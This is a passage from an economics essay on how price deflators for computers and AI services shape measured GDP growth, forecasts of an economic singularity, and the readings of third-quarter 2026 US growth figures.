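| Test | Nordhaus's result | Effect of a flat deflator |
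|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous | Exaggerates its distance from one |
| Productivity growth rising | Negative | Makes TFP growth look too high in a country that imports its computers |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive, singularity about 100 years away | None |
| Ratio of capital to output accelerating | Negative | Makes capital grow too slowly |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive, more than 100 years away | Overvalues old machines |
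| TFP rising outside information technology | Negative | Pushes the test towards positive |

Three of the tests depend largely on the price of computing. The first is the elasticity. If spending on computing rises 10% relative to spending on labour while its relative price falls 5%, the elasticity is about 2.9. If the price really fell 20%, it is about 1.4. Both are above one, so understating the price decline doesn't reverse the result. But if measured computer prices rise faster than wages while firms spend more on computers relative to labour, the same arithmetic gives an elasticity below one, and BEA's index has been rising. Recent data are a poor basis for estimating the elasticity, though, because AI has created new uses for computers, so firms would be buying more of them at any given price.

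The ratio of capital to output is the growth indicator most exposed to errors in hardware prices. Nordhaus found that the overall ratio had been falling slowly since 1960, with information capital rising only modestly relative to output. A constant error in the measured rate of price decline would understate this rise but not hide an acceleration, since it takes the same amount off growth every year. A growing error can hide an acceleration, and this may have happened. BEA's *Imports of goods* price index for computers fell 10.5% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.5% a year from 2012 to 2024.

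The last test is whether measured TFP has risen in the industries that use computers, as it would if computers had improved in ways the statistics missed. Nordhaus saw no broad rise through 2014. TFP growth for the whole economy was still close to zero in the year to the first quarter of 2026, which doesn't suggest that a large hidden improvement is reaching output.

The two positive tests, which produce the dates for rapid growth, hardly depend on computer prices. Capital's share of income is one current-dollar amount divided by another. It had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and in Nordhaus's model growth passes 20% a year when the share reaches about 80%. If the trend continues, that happens around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital's share of the capital stock is also measured in current dollars. BEA needs a price index to revalue old machines,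 but an index that stays flat while prices fall overvalues them and makes this share too high. Correcting the index would move the date further away.

A better deflator would change the evidence on two or three tests without bringing the projected singularity much closer. The bigger weakness is that Nordhaus extrapolated from a period when computer spending barely grew. American firms spent about $100 billion on computers in both 1999 and 2016, according to BEA's nominal series, but by the second quarter of 2026 they were spending at an annual rate of $406 billion. In Nordhaus's latest data, computers and related equipment were a falling share of the capital stock. Anyone repeating that test today would probably find a rising share, whichever deflator they used.

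### A growth model that depends on price-performance

Nordhaus's simulation shows where the deflator does matter. Output comes from labour and capital, and a dollar of capital becomes more productive every year:

output = F(A × K, L)

K is capital in dollars, A is its quality and L is labour. The growth rate of A represents how fast hardware price-performance improves. Nordhaus set it at 10% a year, held labour constant and chose an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. In his simulation, output growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years.

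With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital, A × K. If capital starts with a third of income, that ratio is 0.5, and an 80% share means a ratio of 4. The ratio therefore has to rise eightfold, and effective capital has to grow about 33,000-fold (8 to the fifth power). Suppose K grows 5% a year. Ignoring the acceleration along the way, the wait depends on how fast hardware improves:

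| Improvement in hardware per year | Growth of effective capital | Years until capital's share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 213 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 72 |
| 30% | 36.5% | 33 |

A modeller who took the rate of improvement from a flat server index would use the top row, and one who took it from GPU price-performance would use a row near the bottom. The same theory would give an answer in centuries for the first modeller and decades for the second.

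The elasticity matters just as much. Lowering it from 1.25 to 1.1 lengthens the wait in the middle row from 72 years to about 159, and at exactly one the share never changes. The example also assumes that all capital improves at the same rate. If only computing improves, and it starts with 3% of income, the middle row takes about 169 years. Nordhaus concluded that the overall elasticity between capital and labour is too close to one to determine from the data whether it is above or below.

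### Two opposite errors

A flat price index can hide fast growth in computing capacity. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, while BEA's real computer investment was 72% higher in the fourth quarter than a year before. The two figures are not directly comparable, because investment measures additions to the stock of machines and includes office laptops, whereas capacity measures the work that the whole AI stock can do. Still, a forecaster could not infer the estimated tripling from the official figure alone.

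A steeply falling hedonic price index can show a boom that buyers cannot yet turn into output. The economics blog Conversable Economist makes this objection to Korinek and McKelvey. Their method adjusts for what AI can do, but beyond some point extra speed and power may be worth little to users, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output doesn't mean a 2,000% rise in value. Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this, writing that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain and that many people use over-powered models for simple tasks.

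Suppose a law firm spends $100,000 on AI this year and again next year, while the quality-adjusted price falls 75%. The firm's real use of AI quadruples. If last year's model was already good enough for its contract reviews, the firm reviews no more contracts than before. The AI company's real output rises, the law firm's productivity falls, and GDP doesn't change. If the firm had bought an American-made server instead, GDP would have risen on delivery, even if the server sat idle.

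Evidence from buyers can help tell these errors apart. If firms are putting hidden capacity to good use, their sales per hour worked should rise, and they should use AI for more of their work. Soto and colleagues found that industries more exposed to AI had faster productivity growth, but that the trends had been fairly steady over time, so AI need not be the cause. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI little or not at all. For now, a boom in AI output measured with hedonic prices would probably be much larger than the gains in what buyers produce with it. That could change quickly, and low adoption today doesn't mean the capacity isn't real.

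### How large could the error become?

Korinek and McKelvey argue that mismeasured AI could distort GDP far more in the future, though they do not claim that it distorts GDP much today. They accept the finding of Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf that earlier errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Better chips and free internet services made people more productive or better off only as fast as people could use them, which limited the effect of any error. AI may be able to replace labour. If it does, the supply of workers will no longer limit how much output extra computing produces, and errors in measuring that computing could become far larger.

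They also expect prices to behave differently. At present each model competes mainly with earlier models, so the price of a given level of ability collapses, which cancels most of the growth in revenue. Once AI can do a worker's job, buyers will compare its price with wages, and the price may fall more slowly or even rise. Growth in capacity would then start to show up in GDP, possibly suddenly. Anyone who took that jump as the start of the acceleration would date the acceleration too late.

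Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement they measure had passed into final output. The bound depends heavily on their deflator for AI services, which falls 94% a year. The deflator follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, which overstates the fall in prices for customers as a whole, and adjusts for the growing length of models' answers. If it fell 40% a year, as Zhu's main index does, real AI services would have grown about fourfold in 2025 rather than 39-fold, and the bound would be far lower.

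For hardware, the size of the sector and the share of imports set a tighter limit. An error in prices moves GDP growth by roughly

hardware's share of GDP × share made at home × price error

A 20-point error in hardware price growth shifts GDP growth by one point if hardware is 5% of GDP and America makes all of it (0.05 × 20 = 1). If America imports three quarters of it and the import price index has the same error, only a quarter of the error remains in GDP, and hardware has to be 20% of GDP to shift growth by one point. Allowing for the change in weights lowers these thresholds to about 4.4% and 18%. Computer investment was about 1.3% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, so with three quarters imported, a 20-point error would have changed GDP growth by less than 0.1 points.

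This bound moves because spending on computers is growing quickly. Dollar investment in computers rose 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If that continued and the rest of the economy kept its pace, computers would pass 5% of GDP in a little over three years and 20% in under seven. The 20% figure is hard to believe, since it exceeds what American firms now spend on all investment. Reaching 5% is conceivable, but it would be enough only if most of the machines were made in the United States.

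AI services are more likely to cause a large error, since most of them are produced domestically. Zhu's matched-model and hedonic indices differ by 33 points a year. With a gap that large, sales to final users would have to reach 3% of GDP to shift measured growth by a percentage point. Korinek and McKelvey put total AI services revenue in 2025 at $164 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. If it kept growing at 142% a year, it would pass 3% in about two years, but much of that revenue comes from other firms rather than final users.

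The bound is a good guide to official growth figures for the next year or two, when an error in hardware prices can hide tenths of a percentage point at most. It would be unreliable if AI replaced workers on a large scale, because it takes spending shares as given and those shares would change. Forecasters who expect that should watch the dollar share of AI services sold to final users, which can be measured without a deflator. BEA may soon make this easier, since its director promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora (2026)).

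### Checking a published growth rate

A reader can check a growth rate for computers or AI hardware in six steps:

1. Find the deflator. For computer investment it is a mixture of producer and import price indices.
2. Check how the agency builds it and what it has done lately. Watch for long flat runs followed by a jump.
3. Recover the growth in dollars and divide it by two other plausible price changes, one higher and one lower.
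4. Subtract imports before drawing conclusions about GDP.
5. Compare the result with physical quantities such as chips, memory or power.
6. Wait for the revisions, or at least avoid resting much on a first estimate.

The third quarter of 2026 is a good test because prices were changing quickly. In the first estimate, real computer investment grew at a 37.4% annual rate and its price index rose at a 13.1% rate, so spending grew at about 55%.

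In the first quarter of the year, import prices for computers rose 5.2%, the index for computers made in America barely moved, and BEA's investment price index rose 3.3%, which is consistent with an import weight of about two-thirds in the BEA index. BLS's *Import Price Index (End Use)* for computers was still rising later in the year, from 49.4 in June to 52.7 in September and 54.1 in October. The July jump in the domestic desktop index may include increases from earlier months.

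In the higher alternative, prices for all computers follow the import index, whose third-quarter average was 5.0% above the June level, or about 21.5% at an annual rate. In the lower one, BEA's index reflects the shortage but misses all the improvement in hardware, which continues at the long-run rate for GPUs of 32% more operations per dollar each year.

| Assumed price change | Annual rate | Real computer investment | Contribution to GDP growth before imports |
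|---|---|---|---|
| All computers follow the import index | +21.5% | +28% | 0.3 points |
| BEA's index | +13.1% | +37.4% | 0.4 points |
| BEA's index missed all GPU-style improvement | −14% | +81% | 0.8 points |

The last row is an upper limit, since laptops and ordinary servers improve more slowly than GPUs and BEA's index surely captures some of the gains. Even so, it raises the contribution by only 0.4 points. If two-thirds of the machines are imported and are subject to the same error, measured GDP growth was about 0.15 points too low.

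The effect of net imports is harder to estimate. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) called AI's net contribution modest, and the blog put it at about zero using revised data. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler, cited in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), estimated that imports of AI equipment, including telecommunications gear, reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points. They linked the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, such as silicon wafers, that was due in December.

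Neither result means that AI added nothing to growth or subtracted from it. In the fourth quarter of 2025, computer imports ran at $436 billion a year, according to BEA's *Imports of goods* series in dollars, while computer investment ran at $325 billion. The difference includes consumers' laptops, parts for American server makers and machines still in warehouses. Inventories were the main reason the first estimate of third-quarter growth exceeded the second quarter's. Any hardware that firms stockpiled before the tariff would be part of that increase, and calculations that count only investment and imports miss it.

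Imports also swing from quarter to quarter, so a four-quarter average is safer here too. BEA's *Real Imports of goods* shows computer imports rising 21% in the first quarter of 2026 and falling 6% in the second, while dollar investment in computers rose in both.

Memory shipments are the clearest physical quantity to compare with this quarter's growth figures. Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM shipments rose only about 4% over the year. Investment in computers could hardly have grown 81% in real terms with so little extra memory, unless makers diverted a lot of memory from phones and laptops to servers. They did divert some, so this evidence favours the lower growth estimates without ruling out the highest. A better check would be the number of accelerators delivered in the quarter, weighted by performance. Epoch AI's data on chip sales can be used for this, but they are worldwide,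 and a chip sold in September may not be running by the end of the month.

Within four weeks, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised estimated real GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Growth in current dollars rose by less, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so about a third of the upward revision came from lower estimates of price increases. BEA left its consumer price figures unchanged but cut its estimate of the rise in prices of everything Americans bought from 3.0% to 2.7%. The cut must have come from investment goods or government purchases. Computers alone are unlikely to explain it, because they make up 1.3% of GDP and their measured price change would have had to fall by more than 20 points. BEA may still have revised the computer price index by a smaller amount, so the 13.1% and 37.4% figures both need updating before anyone relies on them.

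According to the same release, real gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earned instead of what they spent, grew 4.4%. This supports the estimate of GDP in current dollars but cannot be used to check prices, because BEA converts income into real terms with the GDP price index. BEA will publish a third estimate in late December and revise the quarter again in its annual update next September.
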